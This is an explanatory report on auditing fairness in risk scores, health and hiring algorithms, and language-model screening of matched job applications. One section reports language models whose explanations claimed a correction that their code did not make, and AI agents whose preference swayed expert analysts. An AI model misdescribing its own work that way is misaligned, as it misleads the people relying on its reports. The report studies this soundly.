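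ProPublica's counts also allow a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates comes from base rates. If Black defendants had the same PPV and TPR but the base rate of white defendants, their false positive rate would be about 27% instead of 45%. Raising only the base rate in the white defendants' figures to that of Black defendants gives 38% instead of 23%. Either way, the difference in base rates accounts for some 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points. This calculation doesn't explain why a larger share of Black defendants had a new arrest.

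If developers make the error rates equal, the predictive values differ between groups instead. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) illustrates this with the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. In Broward County, where 17.3% of defendants were counted as reoffending violently under a broad definition of violence, 47% of flags were correct. With the same ratio of true to false positive rates, only 18% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 5%, and 8% at a base rate of 2%. At 2%, a court that detained everyone flagged would hold about 12 people to prevent one offence.

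Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version that doesn't depend on a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that of the people who receive a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
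- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. It can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to one of those two cases. Better models can therefore reduce the conflict, but they won't remove it as long as prediction is imperfect and base rates differ. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to scores from a panel of experienced judges.

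When base rates are equal across groups, a system can meet all three fairness conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. It can also meet them by giving everyone the same score, which would be useless. An auditor who finds no gap on any fairness measure therefore still has to check whether the system predicts anything.

### How to argue for one measure

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a measure. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical idea rather than a statistical one. The arguments for each measure are mostly about what happens to people after the prediction.

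The argument for error rates is easiest to see when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which every flagged defendant receives the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference between Black and white defendants is then:

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If sentences could range from nothing to 12 months, then with COMPAS's error rates, Black defendants who don't reoffend would get about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who don't. If the only choice were jail or no jail, they would be 1.9 times as likely to go to jail. Judges don't follow a score so mechanically, so these figures show what could result from the error rates, not what happened in Florida. Still, a defendant who would not have reoffended has little reason to care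 that high-risk flags were equally reliable for both groups overall.

Calibration removes one incentive for decision-makers to treat groups differently. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if a score of 7 means a higher risk for men than for women, a decision-maker who knows this has an incentive to treat men and women with that score differently. Calibration also has a long history in educational and psychological testing, where it is among the accepted standards of fairness.

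However, calibration is a weak safeguard on its own. A score that gave every Black defendant in ProPublica's data a 51% risk and every white defendant a 39% risk would be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it ignored everything about each person except their race. A gap in error rates also doesn't by itself show that the developer did anything wrong or could easily do better. The system in the worked example was equally reliable for both groups and still had a fourfold gap in false positives.

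One way to correct such a gap is to keep the PPVs equal and flag fewer people in the group with more false positives. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants this way would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend, up from 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, which courts could do by setting a different threshold for each race. The error rates could then match with a much smaller loss of accuracy, but two defendants with the same score might be treated differently because of their race, which is generally suspect under US law.

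The choice of measure should probably depend on what a flag does. False positives deserve the most attention when a flag brings a penalty. Some risk scores instead decide who gets help, and there false negatives matter more because the people who lose out are those the system misses. Calibration matters whenever someone reads the score as a probability. An auditor who has the four counts can report all of these measures together with the base rates, which takes almost no extra work and makes it harder for either side to quote only the number that favors it. Vadlamani and colleagues describe an automated auditing tool that confirmed both ProPublica's claim and Northpointe's from the same data, because each claim was true under its own definition.

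### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

All of these measures except the selection rate compare predictions with a recorded outcome, so they can't reveal a problem with the record itself. COMPAS is meant to predict new crimes, but the data contain new arrests, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

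If 40% of each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other, the recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%. A score that predicts arrests accurately will rate the more heavily policed group 1.5 times as risky, and an audit against arrest records will find the score calibrated. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policing in the United States concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods. This may explain part of the gap in base rates between Black and white defendants, but the Broward County data can't show how much.

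The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called its label. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) uses the term label bias when the label differs systematically from the quantity people care about. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives several examples. A London medical school trained an admissions program on its own past decisions, and the program learned to screen out women and racial minorities. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find benefit fraud, but its label recorded whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which could be an honest mistake.

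### The health-cost algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, Science, 2019) is the most influential study of label bias. Many US health systems offer extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems buy software to identify the patients who need them most. The researchers studied one widely used commercial program, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year and did not use race as an input.

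The researchers obtained scores and health records for 49,618 primary care patients at a large academic hospital, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were white. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration by the support programme. Because the records covered costs and illnesses, the researchers could test the score against the costs it predicted and the health needs it was supposed to represent.

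Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the program would have passed an ordinary calibration check of its cost predictions. But Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to receive the same priority. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness at the same score.

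The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients in the sample than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A model that predicts costs accurately will reproduce that difference, and its accuracy makes the bias hard to see.

To estimate the effect, the researchers ran a simulation. Starting at the cut-off, they replaced healthier white patients who had qualified with sicker Black patients who had just missed out, until the patients at the margin were equally sick in both groups. This raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. By this estimate, the bias had cut the number of Black patients identified for extra help by more than half.

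The exact size of the correction depends on using the number of chronic conditions as the measure of need, and that number leaves out conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients are more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the study measured.

The researchers also trained new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. When the model predicted total costs, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. The developer then confirmed the original result on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as costs. That version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

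The experiment showed that the developer could greatly reduce the bias, but not how many health systems adopted a corrected version, and there seems to be no public audit of the product in use since then. Researchers mostly still cite the 2019 figures. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, counts the case among three well-known failures of medical AI and offers the hypothesis that hospitals completed their risk assessments and approvals without staff properly understanding the software. Better-informed staff might have questioned the use of costs, but the usual accuracy test would have given them no reason to.

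### Detecting a distorted label

Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the problem because they had detailed health records to compare with the costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called AEquity that looks for distorted labels in a small sample before anyone builds the full system.

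The method assumes that if a label means the same thing for two groups, the people who receive it should be similar in both. If "high risk" picks out moderately ill white patients and very ill Black patients, the two sets of records will have different patterns. To measure this, the researchers use an autoencoder, a model that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. They train it on increasingly large samples from one group and use the rate at which its errors fall to estimate how many records it needs to learn that group's patterns. They repeat this for the other group and compare the two estimates on a logarithmic scale.

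Gulamali and colleagues tested AEquity on the health-cost problem with 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. They compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible labels. Among patients labelled high risk by total costs, the gap between Black and white patients was 0.47, meaning the autoencoder needed about 1.4 times as many records for one group as for the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. AEquity therefore used about 3% of the available data to identify the same label that Obermeyer and colleagues had found to be fairer. Models trained on the three labels had similar predictive power, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference in bias.

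This result is promising, but the answer to the problem was already known. Among low-risk patients, gaps remained under every label, though they were smaller when the label was chronic conditions. A gap can also have a cause other than bias, for example if the high-risk patients in one group are older, and the method doesn't identify the cause. It compares only the labels that someone has recorded. A hospital that had recorded only costs could learn that its label was suspect but would have no better one to choose.

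Coston's check instead tests whether a score predicts something it shouldn't, such as race, as well as it predicts the intended outcome. The auditor first rescales the score separately for each of the two, so that differences in base rates don't distort the comparison. The auditor then measures how far each person's score is from the intended outcome and from the thing it shouldn't predict. The model passes only if its errors on the intended outcome are clearly smaller.

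Coston applied the test to a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with race and 0.22 with first-year grades. A version trained to hide race also failed, even though its predictions were less correlated with race (0.10) than with grades. Failure is inconclusive because the model may be tracking race or the data may be too limited to tell, and 93% of the people in this dataset were white. The test would probably not have detected the health-cost problem if the auditor had accepted cost as a reasonable stand-in for need, since the program predicted costs very well.

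### Language models that choose the target

Analysts used to choose what to predict themselves, but many now ask a language model to write the predictive model for them. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic could avoid choosing the wrong target when past decisions had changed the outcomes in the data.

One example is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Some children in serious danger will have no later reports because an investigation led to help for the family. A model trained on all past calls can learn that children like them are low risk and recommend ignoring the next such call. Staff need to know the risk if nobody investigates. One solution is to train the model only on calls that staff chose not to investigate. This works if the records contain everything relevant that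 influenced the staff's decisions, and if staff left some cases of every type uninvestigated.

Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six older models produced code that dealt with the problem in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of responses for child welfare, 2% for healthcare, and 78% for an employment task. When the prompt explained how the decisions affected the outcomes and what the predictions were for, the newer models almost always wrote suitable code.

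The written explanations did not reliably match the code. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not correct for this. An analyst who read only the explanation might assume that it did. Analysts may also be slow to overrule a model's choice of target. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly instructed AI agents to favour one outcome measure over another, and 92% of the expert analysts working with them chose the measure their agent favoured.

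## Auditing the record of real decisions

An auditor who has chosen a measure can apply it to decisions a system has already made. Many organisations keep a log of these, with one row per application giving the date, the score and the outcome. The log covers real people in the proportions in which they applied. The auditor has to obtain the log, find out which group each person belongs to, decide which decisions to count together, and allow for differences that arise by chance across what may be hundreds of comparisons.

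Bommasani and colleagues had to do all of this for pymetrics, whose models scored about 4.2 million job applications between 2018 and 2022. Their study of hiring algorithms is the largest so far.

### Obtaining the log

Companies rarely share decision logs, and the terms of sharing affect how far others can trust the results. pymetrics had 30 days to review each draft and could demand only the removal of confidential company information. It could also start fixing any problem before publication and have the paper describe its efforts. The university could not share the data and had to delete it when the agreement expired at the end of 2025. The researchers have published their code, but nobody else can rerun it on the records without a new agreement with the company.

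Each applicant had played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and altruism. Each job had its own model, trained on the game results of at least 50 current staff. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants.

Each applicant in the log also had an ID that stayed the same across employers, so the researchers could see whether the same people kept failing. Hardly any other hiring data includes such an ID.

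But the log doesn't show what happened after the recommendation. The researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. That seems reasonable, although some employers divided the scores into finer tiers, and outsiders don't know how often recruiters advanced low-scoring applicants anyway.

### Attaching group labels

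To measure a racial gap in a log of decisions, an auditor needs to know the applicants' race, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. pymetrics asked in an optional survey after the games, but most applicants have no race on record. Only 3.6% of all applicants identified themselves as Black, though that is still about 120,000 people.

Self-reported demographic data has two weaknesses. People who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, and the options may not fit the people answering. For example, pymetrics used the US government's racial categories even though its applicants came from around the world, and the most common city in the data was London.

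Pymetrics had itself looked into non-response. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that the company compared its survey with the records of four employers and found about 5,600 people in both. Across demographic groups, applicants were more willing to disclose their race or gender to pymetrics than to the employer. This is mildly reassuring, but it was an internal study of four clients and provided no information about people who disclosed to neither.

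The alternative is to estimate race from a person's name and address. US health researchers and lending regulators have used a method that combines census figures on surnames with figures on neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(neighbourhood | race)

Suppose an applicant has a surname shared by people who are 20% Black and 80% white, and Black people are five times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weights are 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for Black and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for white, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.0 / 1.8, or about 56%. The auditor can then assign the applicant to the more likely group or count them as 0.56 of a Black applicant.

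These estimates cover everyone in the log, but many are wrong, and even random errors tend to hide bias. Suppose an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. If 30% of the people whom the method labels Black are really white, and 5% of those it labels white are really Black, the auditor will measure rates of 49.3% and 39.5%, a ratio of 0.80, and the employer will pass.

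Errors that aren't random can instead make the racial gap look too large. The method tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If they are also better off and more successful as applicants, the people it does label Black will have a lower success rate than Black applicants as a whole.

Bommasani and colleagues had no applicant names, so they relied on self-reports alone. They expect their figures to understate the total harm, because they couldn't count affected applicants who gave no race and couldn't test positions where too few people had given one. That is surely right for the number of people affected, but the true share of positions with a gap could be higher or lower than reported, since the untested positions might be better or worse than the tested ones.

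### Choosing which decisions to count together

A vendor's log mixes many jobs at many employers, and the result can depend on whether the auditor pools them. Suppose two positions attract the same numbers of applicants:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Position B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 62 of 100 (62%) | 1.24 |
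| Both together | 180 of 400 (45%) | 86 of 200 (43%) | 0.96 |

At position A, the ratio is far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, and z is about 2.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At position B, Black applicants do better. Combining the two positions gives a ratio of 0.96, which passes the rule. But an applicant the model rejected for position A doesn't benefit from the higher rate at position B, which may be a different job at a different company.

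US guidelines assess each job separately because combined totals can hide bias. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but could still recommend equal numbers of men and women overall. Even so, official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let vendors merge data from many employers.

Splitting the data by position leaves fewer applicants in each group, so real gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. Following official guidance, the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, 772 of the 1,746 positions remained.

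### What the pymetrics records showed

Pooled across all positions, pymetrics' recommendations pass the four-fifths rule easily. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Separate tests of each position gave a different picture:

| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
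|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.80%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.46%) |

The correction deals with the number of tests. With 772 tests at the usual 5% threshold, an auditor should expect about 39 significant gaps by luck alone, even if every model treated everyone alike. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works as follows:

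1. For each position, calculate the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups had equal chances.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare each with a threshold that rises along the list. With 772 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05 ÷ 772, or about 0.00006, and the 100th smallest below 100 times that, about 0.0065.
4. Find the last p-value on the list that meets its threshold, and count that position and all those before it as significant.

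This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to about 5%, or roughly four of the 82. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would be stricter, because it limits the chance of even one false alarm.

Which column to use depends on the purpose. The corrected count is the better estimate of how common the problem is. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected count may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator investigating one employer cares about that employer's positions, not the other 700. The correction removes most of the Hispanic cases but well under half of the Black and Asian ones, so the Black and Asian findings hold under either count.

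The 10.62% is a share of the positions the researchers could test. The 82 positions are 4.7% of all 1,746, but using that figure would mean counting every untested position as having passed.

Adverse impact against Black applicants was more common in some occupations than in others. After correction, it appeared in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions and 16 of 115 in business and finance, but only 2 of 64 in sales. This breakdown is incomplete because more than half of the tested positions had no occupation code. Pooling positions by occupation would have hidden nearly all of the adverse impact. The average ratio for a whole occupation fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, which had eight tested positions for Black applicants and ten for Asian applicants.

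Gaps between men and women were rare, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. But when the researchers looked at race and gender together, 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That figure is high partly because the auditor compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate, and with more groups, the highest rate is likely to be further above the rest.

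None of this shows that an employer broke the law. Adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation, and an employer may then be able to defend the test as relevant to the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models picked people who would succeed, so they couldn't determine whether the gaps were justified. They also couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well.

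### What the 25.87% figure means

The study's most quoted finding is that 25.87% of applications from Black applicants, 39,986 in all, went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The percentage is based on where people applied, and many of these applications still received a recommendation.

Of the Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one affected position. This is higher than the share of applications that went to affected positions, because someone who applied to three positions counts even if only one of them was affected. If the models had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed, or 7.45% of all the applications they sent. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figure was 29,320 applications, or 3.75%.

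Most accounts of the study confuse these figures somewhere. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, explains the number correctly in the text, but the headline reads "over 25% of Black applicants tainted by bias". The researchers' own summary for the university, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mistakenly refers to 26% of Black applicants, although the paper's figure is for applications.

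Later retellings were even less accurate. In Taiwan, 林 (2026), in *史丹佛報告：AI徵才歧視非裔 恐陷「演算法單一文化」*, wrote that nearly 26% of Black jobseekers faced systemic exclusion and a cycle of repeated rejection. This merges the racial gaps with a separate finding about people whom every employer turned down. The article also reports that the software steered Black applicants away from finance and towards warehouse work, but Stanford HAI had used such a case as a hypothetical to explain pooling.

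Curry (2026) wrote in *Stanford Study* that AI hiring systems are increasing the rate at which employers screen out Black and Asian candidates. Showing an increase would require a comparison with how the same employers hired before they bought the software, which the study doesn't include. The closest comparison is a field experiment by Kline and colleagues, which used fictitious applicants and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of jobs, but it used a different test on different employers.

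### Why the vendor's own checks came out clean

pymetrics had taken more trouble over bias than most vendors. pymetrics (2023) told customers that it proactively debiased each of its algorithms to comply with US employment rules. Wilson and colleagues examined how it did this in the summer of 2020, with access to the source code and to the full data behind one model.

Pymetrics kept a reference group for each model, usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their race and gender, with equal proportions from each demographic group. Before release, a data scientist ran the new model on these players and compared the pass rates. If the model failed the four-fifths rule, the software searched for a different combination of game measurements that passed. If it found none, the company didn't release the model.

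Wilson and colleagues tried and failed to defeat this check by feeding in manipulated data about an employer's current staff. They also confirmed that the models didn't receive race or gender as inputs. The one gap was that the software didn't automatically stop a data scientist from releasing an unchecked model, but pymetrics required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a colleague. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

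pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, before it saw the findings, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The scope probably mattered more than the money. Both sides had agreed in advance to leave out combinations of race and gender, and the auditors examined only the tests that pymetrics ran before release. They did not audit its later checks on real applicants.

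A model can pass on the reference group but fail in use if a job's applicants play the games differently from that group. Wilson and colleagues raised this possibility, and they knew little about which earlier applicants made up the group. They considered the later checks a reasonable safeguard because pymetrics said it would withdraw any model that failed one. The records don't show for which of the 82 positions, if any, those checks caught a failing model, or how quickly.

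The company's own published results on real applicants had also looked good. Across the 52 models with enough Black applicants for a comparison, the ratio of Black to white selection rates averaged 0.93. But the standard deviation was 0.10, so some models very likely fell below 0.8. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment on the newer findings.

### Rejection by every employer at once

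When companies share a vendor, an applicant of any race who fails at one may be judged on the same results at the next. The vendor pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. The weights given to those results varied between models but were often similar. In 42 cases, the same model served positions at more than one company, so anyone who applied to those positions got the same score for each.

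Bommasani and colleagues use the term systemic rejection for failing at every position one applies to. Some of this will happen by bad luck, so they compared the observed rate with a baseline in which each decision is independent of the others. If someone applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the baseline chance of failing at all of them is:

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If four positions each rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, and did so independently, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all of them. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were. The 3% is a rough figure because it uses the average rejection rate. The researchers used the actual rates of the positions each person chose, and they also found more of this systemic rejection than independence predicts, for every number of applications.

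Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, the observed rate was 4%, the figure in the paper's abstract. There were only 522 such people, so 4% is about 21 of them. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. Most applicants, 84%, applied only once, so their records can't be used to measure repeated rejection.

It is hard to tell how much of the excess comes from sharing a vendor, because real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate will fail more often everywhere, even if the employers have nothing in common. The researchers therefore ran the same analysis on data from Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies screened in many different ways, and the results were close to what independent decisions would produce. For example, fictitious applicants with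 12 applications heard nothing from any employer 4.7% of the time, compared with a predicted 3.7%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally attractive apart from the traits they were testing, so their data contained no clearly strong or weak candidates. With such applicants, one would expect results close to independence whoever did the screening. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the quality of the pymetrics applicants and that this limits their finding. A fair test would need the same real applicants to go through several unrelated vendors, and no outside researcher has such records.

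The researchers also asked whether people could avoid being rejected everywhere by applying more widely. The same game results always produce the same score, so pymetrics could run its models on people who had never applied for those jobs. It scored 1,000 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models and got usable results for 939. The least successful of them still got recommendations from 52 models.

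Because no one applies for 495 jobs, the researchers limited the set of models for each person. They kept only models that had assessed someone who was also assessed by one of that person's models, assuming that such people have similar interests and constraints. This left an average of 145 models per person. They then drew models at random from each person's set and counted how many people failed every one drawn. It took 25 draws per person for that share to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

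In a sample of 939, a rate of 0.1% is about one person, so the figure of 25 is approximate. It still suggests that most systemic rejection isn't permanent, since nearly every applicant is recommended by some of the models. But a recommendation only brings an applicant to a recruiter's attention, so the number of applications needed to get an interview would be higher.

### A public employment agency in Barcelona

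pymetrics' models made a recommendation by themselves, which makes its log fairly easy to interpret. In many organisations people and software take turns. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, an audit published in August 2026, examined such a case at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. An employer sends in a vacancy, and an analyst turns it into filters and keywords. A commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching candidates, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer chooses.

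The audit covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. It divided the process into seven stages and calculated impact ratios for different groups, salary levels and types of contract.

The overall figures for men and women looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different:

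| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for better-paid and full-time work. The process also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were, on average, €1,147 a year lower than those for men. The gap appeared within 15 of 20 sectors, so differences in the industries where men and women work do not fully explain it. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women.

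The fair total is for hiring and the gaps are in shortlisting, so Galdón-Clavell is only partly right to present this as a case of fair totals hiding unfair parts, like the pymetrics results. The overall shortlisting rate also differed between men and women, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. Barcelona Activa doesn't routinely learn what employers do with its shortlists, so the hiring figure may be incomplete.

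People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contained none. They may never have registered, or their records may have been removed by the analysts' filters or deleted during data cleaning. An auditor who compared only the groups present in the log would have missed their absence, which is a good reason to check any log against the population it should cover.

Some of the smaller results are hard to rely on. The shortlisting rate for non-binary candidates was 3.51%, less than a third of the rate for men, but it is based on 285 entries, about ten of which were shortlisted. The audit also reports that 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU reached employers. That is less than one person, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The totals for men and women, over 240,000 each, are also inconsistent with the statement that 24% of the records lack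 gender.

The main gaps between men and women are based on far larger numbers, so chance is unlikely to explain them. But the data didn't include candidates' skills or experience, so the audit couldn't compare women with equally qualified men. One person can also appear in many entries. An ordinary significance test treats each entry as separate evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

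The audit could not establish whether the software or the analysts caused the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did so. Barcelona Activa also kept no record of the keywords analysts used, the candidates the platform left out, or the reasons for dropping someone from a shortlist. TalentClue didn't disclose how it ranks people. Barcelona Activa could fix part of this without the vendor's help by saving each search an analyst runs.

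## Testing language models with matched job applications

The Barcelona audit couldn't show whether analysts had passed over women who were as qualified as the men they shortlisted, because the log didn't record skills. A matched test avoids this problem by using invented applicants. The tester writes an application, makes a copy that differs only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and submits both. If the decisions favour one set of names across thousands of such pairs, a difference in qualifications can't be the reason.

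### The original experiments on employers

Researchers first used the method to test human employers. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 made-up résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with names such as Emily Walsh and 6.45% of those with names such as Lakisha Washington.

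An employer who received the same résumé twice would notice, so the researchers usually sent four different résumés to each ad, two stronger and two weaker. They assigned the names at random, so the résumés with White names and those with Black names were equally strong on average. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance.

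Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger version, using the fictitious applications that Bommasani and colleagues later used for comparison. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for the other details on the applications. On average, employers contacted men and women at the same rate, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

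Researchers usually use these two experiments as the human baseline when they test language models. Both stop at the first contact from an employer, so, as Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge, they don't show who would have got the job or at what salary.

### Building a matched test for a language model

A tester can give a language model the same job application twice, changing only the name, without the first reading affecting the second. This is a stricter comparison than anyone could make with an employer, who might notice the duplicate.

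Researchers have to choose the names carefully. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were much more common in one race than the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are statistically distinctive but that many people did not associate with Black men. A name can also suggest social class. Kline and colleagues checked for this by comparing first names within each race and sex, and found that chance could explain any differences in contact rates. Employers therefore seem to have reacted mainly to the race and sex that a name suggested.

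Each name also has to appear on the same applications as the names it is compared with. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe nearly getting this wrong. When they reworded their instructions for a subset of applications, the ratings seemed to shift against Black names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black names in that subset were on weaker applications, and the shift shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

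The tester then keeps the wording of the prompt the same, because changing it can change the result. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of a request to write a hiring email. The tester also chooses the form of the model's answer, which can be a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a salary estimate.

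Some testers add a third copy with no name, because comparing two names shows the gap between them but not whether the model is marking one down or the other up. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used nameless résumés as a control and found that one Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant for a fraud job lower whenever the résumé had a name, whether Black, Hispanic or White. It also found that a Claude model rated a well-qualified human resources applicant higher with either a male or a female name than with no name.

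### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the largest recent test of this kind in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings from large US companies and invented four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers submitted the pairs to 14 models.

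The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether an applicant should get a phone interview, answering only "yes" or "no". Each prompt covered one applicant and included the company, job title, location and date of the posting, but no job description. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so the model would always give its most likely answer.

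A second test compared male and female names, with twice as many pairs. In this table, a plus sign means the model favoured White or male names, and a minus sign means it favoured Black or female names. Gaps marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Model | "Yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
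| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
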